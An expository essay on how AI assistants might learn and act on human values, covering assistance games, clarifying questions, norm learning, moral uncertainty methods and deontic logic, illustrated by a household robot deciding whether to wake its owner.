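Suppose that last week the robot offered to wake the owner for a parcel, which it knew was worth 2 to him, and he declined. Accepting would have been worth −2 to him if waking costs 4, and 1 if it costs 1. With β = 1, he would decline with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The robot started with equal credences, so its credence that waking costs 4 rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The expected cost is now 3.3, so waking him tonight is worth −0.3, and the robot lets him sleep.

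If the designer had set β to 0.5, the same refusal would have raised that credence only to 0.66. The expected cost would have stayed just under 3, so the robot would still have woken him. The decision therefore depends on an assumption about how carefully the owner chooses. His refusal can't confirm that assumption, because behaviour alone does not in general separate what people want from how well they pursue it.

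### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The standard form of this idea comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. They saw two problems with building a helpful robot this way. If the robot adopted the inferred function as its own, then after watching people get coffee in the morning it would learn to want coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them. The method also assumes that the human ignores the observer while doing the task, which leaves no room for teaching.

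They therefore described the situation as a game between a human and a robot:

1. A starting state and a value of θ come from a probability distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ, and the robot does not.
3. Both players observe the state of the world and choose an action.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ, and each sees what the other did.
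5. The world moves to a new state and the players choose again, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the robot benefits from learning θ even though nobody rewards it for learning, and the human benefits from teaching the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

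Their main example is about office supplies. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. It can't learn more, so it does best by acting on the average, 1/6. Ninety staples are worth 75 in expectation and the even mix is worth 50, so the robot makes staples. The household robot likewise acts on its average cost of 2.5 unless it can get more evidence.

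The office example also shows why a human would teach the robot. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and she earns 1.02 by making two of them but only 1 by making one of each. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 0.02 less at first, but the robot then makes the even mix, worth 50. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would conclude from this choice that θ was exactly 0.5.

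Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones, and then earned more reward. The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects the human to act randomly, and if it expects perfection, many different reward functions predict the same path.

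### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the robot could also ask the owner's sister, who is still up and knows how much he minds being woken. If her answer is 1, the robot will wake him, which is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If her answer is 4, it will wait, which is worth 0. Each answer has probability 0.5, so asking first has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.5 for waking him without asking. The robot should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 for her answer.

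After the second call, the robot's credence that the message is urgent is 0.63, and waking him is worth 2.3 if the cost is 4 and 5.3 if it is 1. The robot is as unsure of the cost as before, but it should wake him in either case. The sister's answer is therefore now worth nothing, because a question has value only if some answer to it would change what the robot does.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants built on language models. In its system, REVOIR, θ is a plain-language description of what the user wants. Nobody could list every possible intention in advance, so a language model proposes a few and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, the assistant simulates the answers that users with those intentions would give, updates on each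 answer, and estimates how well it could then act. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying, is higher than the value of acting at once.

On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it did somewhat better than an assistant that always asked. A language model played the users, so it is not yet clear whether REVOIR can infer real people's preferences as well.

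In a separate question-answering task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the assistant with little effort after it had acted. REVOIR then often acted without asking first, because it could learn as much from a correction as from an answer. A household robot could reasonably do the same when turning up the heating, which the owner can turn back down, but not when it might wake him, because a correction would come too late.

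### Larger games and stubborn robots

For years, researchers could solve these games only when they were tiny, because the robot has to plan for all the ways its beliefs might change. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation because it uses the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, most studies considered about ten possible goals or fewer.

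Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human knows which house to build, and the assistant must infer this from the human's actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped, because it had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated human, its assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

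Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how this assistant responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

The project also tested Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of human choice, and it did badly. A simulated player that approximated it completed 79 per cent of a Minecraft house in three minutes, while real people had completed 25 per cent. It also predicted their individual moves poorly. Models that imitated recorded players predicted those moves much better, even though the recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results when they trained assistants with a simulated human that combined imitation with planning. If people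 are as hard to model at home as they are in Minecraft, a robot that relies on Boltzmann rationality alone will often draw the wrong conclusions about what its owner wants.

A robot with the wrong idea can also be surprisingly hard to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, imagine a human and a robot who each add one block to a partly built structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, so she places her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is acting as if she were alone. On that assumption, someone who wanted A would certainly start at the side, and someone who wanted B would do so half the time. If the robot's credence in A was b, its new credence is:

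b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Starting from 0.3, this raises the robot's credence only to 0.46, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side and still completed B. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move she makes that turn can stop it from building that shape, however rational it thinks she is.

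Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chose her block with its response in mind. If she wanted B, she would start on top, where the robot could not misunderstand her, so a block at the side must mean A. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot becomes certain of the right shape after one move, whatever its prior. The proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. The robot's responsiveness also has a drawback, because someone who wants B and absent-mindedly starts at the side will now get A.

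People's preferences can also change while the robot is learning them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a different preference in every round and gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such repeated games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

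The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after each round, which a household robot may not. It also requires that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what happens in the game, so it does not cover an owner who gradually gets used to being woken. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

### Inferring norms that people share

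People also do things they would rather not do. A guest who takes a longer route to avoid the owner's bedroom may be following a house rule without caring about his sleep. A robot that explains all behavior by individual rewards would have to infer that she prefers the longer route.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that people tell norms from desires by assuming that everyone in a setting is subject to the same norms, while desires vary from person to person. In an online experiment, 200 Americans read stories about returning a tray in a restaurant and littering in the street. They judged a norm of returning trays less likely to exist after a diner left a tray behind, and more likely again after a bystander asked the diner to return it. Models that included both norms and desires predicted these judgements better than models with only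 one of them.

A robot can learn norms faster than desires because people share norms, so evidence from different people adds up. Suppose taking the short route past the bedroom gives any guest a utility of 1, and breaking a house rule against it subtracts 3. With β = 1, a guest takes the long way with probability 0.27 without the rule and 0.88 with it. A robot that starts with credence 0.1 in the rule and sees three different guests take the long way should raise its credence to about 0.8.

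*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that learn in this way. The agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result that those actions must not bring about. For example, an agent's move must not put it on a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, agents in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

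The agents consider 68 possible norms. Weighing every combination of them would take far too long, so they update their credence in each norm separately, as if it were the only one. An agent then subtracts a penalty from its own reward:

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ P(norm is in force) × cost of breaking it, summed over the norms the agent breaks

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions. By the end, it had accepted 83 per cent of the norms that the others practised, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had accepted were actually practised. For example, it sometimes decided that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so nobody had ever moved in those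 conditions. It also tended to accept overlapping rules, since it updated each norm separately and the same behaviour could count as evidence for several. Conversely, it gave a credence of only 0.4 to a real norm requiring farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

When the experienced agents followed all five norms, the group collected more reward and kept more of the apple fields alive. In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. The population forgot its obligations, however, even with lives of 600 steps, partly because each novice had so few agents in its own role to learn from. Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms. The learners experimented with possible rules, took one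 another's compliance as evidence, and became confident of a shared set, including many rules that served no purpose.

### Whose value judgement is it?

The purposeless rules show that these credences measure only how likely an agent thinks others are to follow a rule. Each agent was right that the others would follow the rule, and its evidence supported nothing more. The agents had no hypotheses about whether the rule was worth following.

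The household robot is in the same position. Its credence of 0.77 that waking the owner lowers his reward by 4 is a belief about what he values, not a value judgement, and it rests entirely on what he did about a parcel. The belief guides the robot because the designer told it to maximise the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose a malicious neighbour copied the robot and told the copy to minimise the owner's reward instead. The copy would have the same credences about how much he minds being woken, but it would wake him when the original would let him sleep.

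Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the robot always to serve the human's reward without adopting that reward function as its own, so that a robot helping someone who wants coffee doesn't come to want coffee itself. The norm-learning agents similarly need to be told how to act on the norms they learn. If their designer set the penalty for breaking norms to zero, they would still learn the norms but would ignore them whenever it suited them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan are relaxed about this, writing of machines, "We can often design them to want to comply with norms."

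The approach solves part of the problem with a fixed table. The designer's notes show that she meant the cost to be 40, and the robot can now treat them as evidence if 40 is among its hypotheses. But if she gave it only 4 and 1 as hypotheses, its credence in 40 is zero, and no evidence will raise it. And if she mistakenly told the robot to serve only the owner, when it should also have considered his guests, no observation of the owner will correct that mistake.

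Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader version of this complaint. Data about what people choose do not establish what anyone ought to choose, and assistance games deal with this by assuming that the human has a utility function and estimating it. In Spizzirri's view, that assumption is itself a normative commitment, so the method only moves the gap between "is" and "ought". Spizzirri also argues that the assumption is false, because values such as liberty and equality have no common scale.

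The claim about scales depends on a contested view of value, and a designer who rejected that view could keep her utility function. The first objection is harder to answer, because even if the owner's preferences fit a utility function perfectly, the robot would still need a reason to treat satisfying them as good. A subjectivist designer would deny that it needs a further reason, but she would be relying on a philosophical theory that the robot cannot question.

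That may be acceptable or even desirable in an assistant, since many people would rather not own a robot with moral views of its own. But suppose the owner is happy for the robot to wake his sick guest over trivial messages, and the robot knows this. It has nothing left to learn about θ, so it wakes her. It cannot consider that he might be wrong, because all of its hypotheses about value are hypotheses about him.

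## Credence over moral theories

An agent that can doubt its owner's judgement needs hypotheses about what is right as well as about what its owner wants. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty take the hypotheses about what is right from moral theories. The agent divides its credence among rival theories, scores the available acts under each theory, and chooses the act with the highest average score, weighted by its credence in each theory.

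Suppose the owner has asked the robot never to wake him, but he would be better off hearing tonight's message now. The robot knows both facts but is still unsure whether it ought to wake him. It has credence 0.6 in a "request theory", on which it should do as he asked, and credence 0.4 in a "benefit theory", on which it should do whatever is best for him. Waking him scores −1 on the request theory and +1 on the benefit theory, while waiting scores 0 on both. The credence-weighted average for waking him is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, which is below the 0 for waiting, so the robot lets him sleep.

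MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call these scores choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an act A is:

EC(A) = Σ Cr(T) × choiceworthiness of A on T, summed over the theories T

Assigning credences to moral theories resembles putting weights on Gibbard's norms, but here the weights are degrees of belief in claims that could be true, and each theory also includes a measure of how much is at stake.

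### The case for averaging

If the robot follows the theory it finds most plausible, its decision will depend on how it counts theories. Suppose it notices that the request theory has two versions, which disagree only about requests made by children, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The benefit theory, at 0.4, is now the most plausible, so the robot wakes him, although nothing relevant to tonight has changed.

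Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the favourite-theory rule, proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain it will never face a case where their recommendations differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent's favourite will then often be a theory it hardly believes. They imagine someone with credence 0.02 in utilitarianism, on which she should produce the largest total benefit, and credence 0.01 in each of 98 slightly different theories that give extra weight to people who are badly off. All 98 favour sharing some resources equally, but under the rule she must follow utilitarianism.

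Choosing the act most likely to be right avoids this problem but ignores how wrong an act might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is 50% confident that the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving either patient the whole dose is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both views, so it has no chance of being right, yet it seems the sensible choice. If a right act scores 0, a slightly wrong one −5, and an extremely wrong one −100, splitting the drug averages −5 and either alternative averages −50.

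MacAskill and colleagues' main positive argument is that an agent should treat moral doubt like factual doubt, for which expected utility is the standard method. In their example, Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different methods, she might have reason to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. They find this bizarre. The argument supports using the same method for both kinds of doubt, whatever that method is. They accept that if an agent should be especially cautious about factual risks, it should be equally cautious about moral ones.

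### Scores without a common unit

The average makes sense only if a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. If the benefit theory scored waking the owner at +2 instead of +1, the total would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, and the robot would wake him. But, as with a utility function, doubling all the theory's scores does not change its own advice. Scores of +1 and +2 can therefore represent the same theory, even though they lead the robot to act differently.

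It is often unclear how to set the exchange rate. A theory of rights may forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and it is not obvious under which theory more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues think that some comparisons are possible even between very different values. They imagine a woman who is evenly divided over whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can have a life with the most pleasure, a life with the most self-realisation, or a life with one cocktail less than the first and one morning's contemplation less than the second. The third life seems clearly right. However, almost any exchange rate would favour it, whereas the robot's decision changes once the benefit theory's score passes 1.5.

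The agent can fix this by rescaling the theories so that their scores vary equally. For each theory, it subtracts the average score from each option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The request theory's scores of −1 for waking and 0 for waiting become −1 and +1. The benefit theory's scores become +1 and −1, whether its original score for waking was 1 or 2. In both cases, the total is now −0.2 for waking and +0.2 for waiting.

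With only two options, however, this method discards the stakes. Every theory that is not indifferent ends up with +1 and −1, so the robot would treat a message about a dying relative like a message about a parcel. It can avoid this by averaging the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, over many situations. Suppose that the benefit theory scores waking him at +1 on nine nights in ten, and at +9 on the tenth, when a relative is in hospital. Its average variance is 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The request theory scores waking him at −1 every night, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The advantage of waking him over waiting is then:

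- Ordinary night: 0.6 × (−1 / 0.5) + 0.4 × (1 / 1.5) = −0.93
- Hospital night: 0.6 × (−1 / 0.5) + 0.4 × (9 / 1.5) = +1.2

Variance normalisation divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Doubling all of a theory's scores also doubles their standard deviation, so the agent's choice doesn't change. This stops a theory with a tiny credence from dominating the decision just because its scores are enormous. But the method assumes that theories should differ in influence only because of their credences. If much more really is at stake on one theory than on another, equalising the variance erases that difference.

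### Rankings, votes and bargains

Some moral theories rank options without giving them scores that could be rescaled. In Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For theories like this, they recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. An option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks below it, and the agent weights those points by its credence in the theory.

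One example is a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him today. One of her moral theories is deontological, meaning it judges acts by rules rather than only by their results.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
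| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If she follows her favourite theory, or chooses the option most likely to be best, she will convict him. Under the Borda rule, a retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. A retrial seems the better choice, since she is certain it is at least second best.

The Borda rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, which makes it sensitive to how the agent divides up its options. With two options, the robot gives waiting 0.6 points and waking 0.4. Suppose it now distinguishes waking him by voice from waking him with a lamp, and both theories rank the voice above the lamp. Waiting gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and the voice gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Adding the worse way of waking him has changed the robot's choice from waiting to waking him by voice.

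Rules that avoid comparing theories can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the robot is evenly divided among three theories and receives three requests. Granting a request is worth +1 on two theories and −5 on the third, which is a different theory each time. A vote among the theories favours granting each request by two to one. But granting all three is worth 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 on every theory, compared with 0 for refusing all three. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that such problems affect the rule he once defended, as well as the Borda rule and variance normalisation.

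In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which each moral theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before they vote, so they can make trades across a series of choices. Since a 60 per cent majority could win every vote without negotiating, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if an option with 40 per cent of the votes had a 40 per cent chance of winning.

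Without a deal, the request delegates would expect a total of −4 over the ten nights described above, and the benefit delegates would expect 0.4 × 18 = +7.2. If the benefit delegates agree to let him sleep on the nine ordinary nights in return for waking him on the hospital night, the totals become −1 and +9. Both groups do better, and the deal doesn't require comparing their units.

The proposal does not specify which deal the delegates should make when several would benefit everyone. Delegates who are certain of their own theories would also see no point in devoting resources to moral inquiry, even if the agent as a whole had good reason to. One suggested remedy is to have each delegate expect the inquiry to support its own theory, although the delegates might then devote too many resources to it.

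### Trials in artificial agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested some of these ideas on agents that learn by trial and error in small grid-world versions of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it towards a single bystander. The agents' utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, and their deontological theory counts only the harm the agent causes by intervening.

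The trials confirmed that the choice of units can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the deontological theory in two versions, scoring the diversion at −1 or at −10. With three people on the track and equal credences, diverting the trolley has a higher simple average than doing nothing in the first version (−1 against −1.5) but a lower one in the second (−5.5 against −1.5). Variance voting, their name for choosing by variance-normalised scores, gave the same results with both versions.

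Another method, Nash voting, trains a separate neural network for each theory. Each network gets the same limited number of votes to cast for or against actions. The program weights the votes by the credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In tests on the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because neither network gained anything by saving votes. The stakes began to matter when the networks had to divide their votes between two trolley problems.

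Nash voting was also bad at finding compromises. In another world, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, or divert it towards two people.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that X people are hit | −X | 0 |

When X is more than 2, diverting the trolley is second best on both theories, so it looks like a fair compromise if the credences are nearly equal. Nash voting almost never chose it, but variance voting often did.

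Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the basic problem, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Neither theory would favour this option, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In a single choice with five people on the track, for example, the −300 raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to about 140, so the utilitarian gap of 4 between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to 0.03 standard deviations. The deontological gap of 1 is still 0.22 standard deviations, so even an agent with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism does nothing.

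Some flaw of this kind may be unavoidable. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that any non-random voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything. An agent could instead pick a theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence in that theory. But if a theory with credence 0.001 favoured shutting down the internet, an agent that chose this way often enough would eventually shut it down.

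Ecoffet and Lehman used simple worlds with two theories and hand-written scores, and they trained each variant only once. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses agents that must plan ahead when both the outcomes and the right theory are uncertain. Its method lets people rank theories by priority, with ties allowed. A ranking needs no exchange rate between theories, but under strict priority the smallest concern under a higher-ranked theory normally outweighs the largest concern under a lower-ranked one.

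Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose changing the credences to suit the situation, though they have not trained an agent this way. They imagine a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need. The robot has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because it has no time to forecast reliably who will need the insulin, it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it scores saving the insulin. It then rescales the credences to 0.13 and 0.87. It keeps the original credences when it scores saving the patient.

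Szabo and Modgil prove that a robot whose credences in moral theories vary by option can choose an act that ranks lower under every theory. In their example, one room scores 1 and 4 under two forms of utilitarianism, and the other scores 0 and 3. The robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates the better room, but 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates the worse one. The weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot enters the worse room. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is necessarily a defect. But a poor forecast is not evidence against utilitarianism. The robot could account for it by changing how many lives it expects the insulin to save, which would not cause this reversal.

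### What the credences measure

Szabo and Modgil mostly treat an agent's credence in a theory as a stand-in for the share of people who favour it, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set credences by surveying the people affected. Both approaches give credences a clear meaning, but they turn them back into beliefs about what people value.

If the robot's 0.6 for the request theory is instead its own confidence that the theory is true, it is harder to say what the number measures. A credence of 0.8 that a sender will ring again can match how often senders ring again, and a bet on it is soon settled. Basic moral truths, if there are any, are usually thought to hold necessarily, so the request theory can't be true 60 per cent of the time, and nobody knows how to settle a bet on it.

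MacAskill and colleagues reply that people have sensible credences in necessary truths all the time. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should have credence 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it needs revising to allow for this, but uncertainty about mathematics already requires that revision. The example shows that such credences make sense, but not how to set them for moral theories, which have no equivalent of the equal digit frequencies behind the 0.1 or of the computer that can settle the bet.

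Ridge's imagined bets on the afterlife suggest another way to interpret a credence, as a measure of what an agent would risk on a moral claim. But choices alone cannot separate credences from stakes here, just as they could not for the urgency of the message. The robot's choices between waking and waiting do not determine its credences in the moral theories unless there is a set way to compare the stakes across those theories.

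Credences in moral theories are also difficult to check against a record of how often they were right. In psychological studies, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, but nobody can compile such a record for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using changes of mind as a substitute. Someone who was 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism but abandoned it a year later was probably overconfident. This test could also reveal unstable credences in a machine, but it would miss credences that were stable and wrong.

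### Doubt about the mixing rule

An agent may also be unsure how to combine the theories. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning with language models, gives the model a list of approaches to moral uncertainty, including following the most defensible theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. If the household robot writes the benefit theory's score as +2, it should wake the owner under simple averaging, but let him sleep if it equalises the variance within tonight's choice. If it is unsure which rule is correct, it seems to need another rule for combining them, and it could be unsure about that rule as well.

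MacAskill and colleagues argue that this regress need not go on forever. Even if an agent could doubt the rule at any given level, it might not be able to doubt the rules at every level at once, and people can barely make sense of the fourth level. They suggest that the agent go up the levels until it reaches a rule it does not doubt, perhaps because it has never considered the question, and then follow that rule. They admit that this gives no answer to an agent that is uncertain at every level. They add that every theory of rational choice faces the same problem, since even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" is a rule that applies to people who reject it.

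A robot's program also has to stop at some level, so the regress won't prevent the robot from acting. But the designer must decide which rule the robot will use at that last level. If she programs it to use simple averaging and gives it no way to change that rule, it will keep averaging even if its own reasoning leads it to conclude that averaging is a mistake.

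## Norms and evaluations as statements with their own logic

The methods for handling moral uncertainty need a score or ranking of every option under every theory. People usually tell a household robot much less, such as "don't wake him at night" or "if you do wake him, apologise". Logicians have tried to write norms like these as explicit statements, with rules for what follows from them. A robot that stored its norms this way could work out that it shouldn't ring a bell beside his bed at night either, and could show the owner which rule it had used.

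### Can one norm follow from another?

In an ordinary valid argument, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A command such as "Let him sleep!" is neither true nor false, so it seems it can't be a premise or a conclusion. Yet people appear to reason with commands all the time. Someone who hears "open the door" and knows that the door won't open until she unlocks it will conclude that she should unlock it. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out this conflict in the 1930s, and philosophers now call it Jørgensen's dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* discusses it alongside the Frege–Geach problem, which raises a similar question about what "wrong" means after "if".

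Jørgensen favoured a solution by Walter Dubislav, which Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* describes in detail. The reasoner describes a situation in which everyone has obeyed the command, draws ordinary conclusions from that description, and turns them back into commands. For example, "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "no human being kills another". It follows that Cain does not kill Abel, which the reasoner turns back into the command that Cain shall not kill Abel.

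This method also yields commands that nobody gave. "The robot delivers the message" implies "the robot delivers the message or burns it". By Dubislav's method, the command "deliver the message" therefore implies "deliver the message or burn it", which the robot could obey by burning the message. Hansen borrows another example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. If a man must support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody, it seems to follow that he must rob somebody.

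Hansen concludes that there is no logic of imperatives. He thinks that people who appear to draw conclusions from commands are describing what is obligatory according to commands already given, and such descriptions can be true or false. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* accepts a logic of norms but also relies on truth. On its account, uttering a norm in the right circumstances makes a normative proposition true, and a later assertion of the same proposition is true or false depending on the norms in force.

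Either account would let the robot reason about its instructions. But "according to the house rules, I ought not to wake him" is a factual belief about the house rules, which the robot could hold while thinking those rules foolish. A cognitivist can avoid the dilemma without either account, because she thinks "I ought not to wake him" is itself true or false, though she then has to explain what makes it true.

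### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard version adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic, so that Op means "it ought to be that p". An act is forbidden if it ought not to happen, and permitted if it is not forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes the analogy between obligation and necessity that inspired this scheme. The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often fail to do what they ought to do.

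Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum see this as a reason to use deontic logic in computer systems, where many constraints are ideals that a system can violate. Unlike a latch on the bedroom door, a norm against waking the owner at night leaves the robot able to wake him, so the robot also needs to know what to do if it does.

Standard deontic logic is surprisingly bad at this. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help. Writing g for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the story has four parts:

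1. Jones ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: not-g → O(not-t).
4. He doesn't go: not-g.

These four statements seem consistent, but they contradict each other in standard deontic logic. One axiom is that if p ought to be the case, and it ought to be that p leads to q, then q ought to be the case. So the first two statements imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The last two imply O(not-t), that he ought not to tell them. Another axiom is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

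The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers several repairs. One drops the axiom against conflicting duties, which removes the formal contradiction but leaves Jones with both duties. Worse, the logic then makes everything obligatory, because anything follows from "t and not-t".

Rewriting the conditionals doesn't work either, because in the story none of the statements follows from the others. If the second statement becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, since an "if" statement in this logic is true whenever its condition is false. If the third becomes O(not-g → not-t), it follows from the first.

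Even without the axiom against conflicts, the original statements also have the odd implication that Jones ought to go without telling his neighbours he is coming. In the encyclopedia's version, the statements about a broken promise imply a duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones remove the contradiction by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. In the example, Jones ideally ought to go and say he is coming, but once it is settled that he won't go, he actually ought not to say so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. It suggests instead that the two obligations apply at different times. A robot that has just woken its owner would need to know which of its obligations it can still act on.

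### Rules that can be defeated

Many systems avoid the paradox by using defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, describe a logic of this kind. An agent has a set of facts, a set of rules and a list of which rules beat which. The symbol ⊙ links a duty to whatever is required if the agent violates that duty. For example:

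drive a car ⇒ cause no damage ⊙ pay compensation ⊙ face foreclosure

A driver must not cause damage. If she does, she must pay compensation, and if she doesn't pay, foreclosure follows. The duty to compensate applies only after she has caused damage, so it never conflicts with the duty to avoid causing it.

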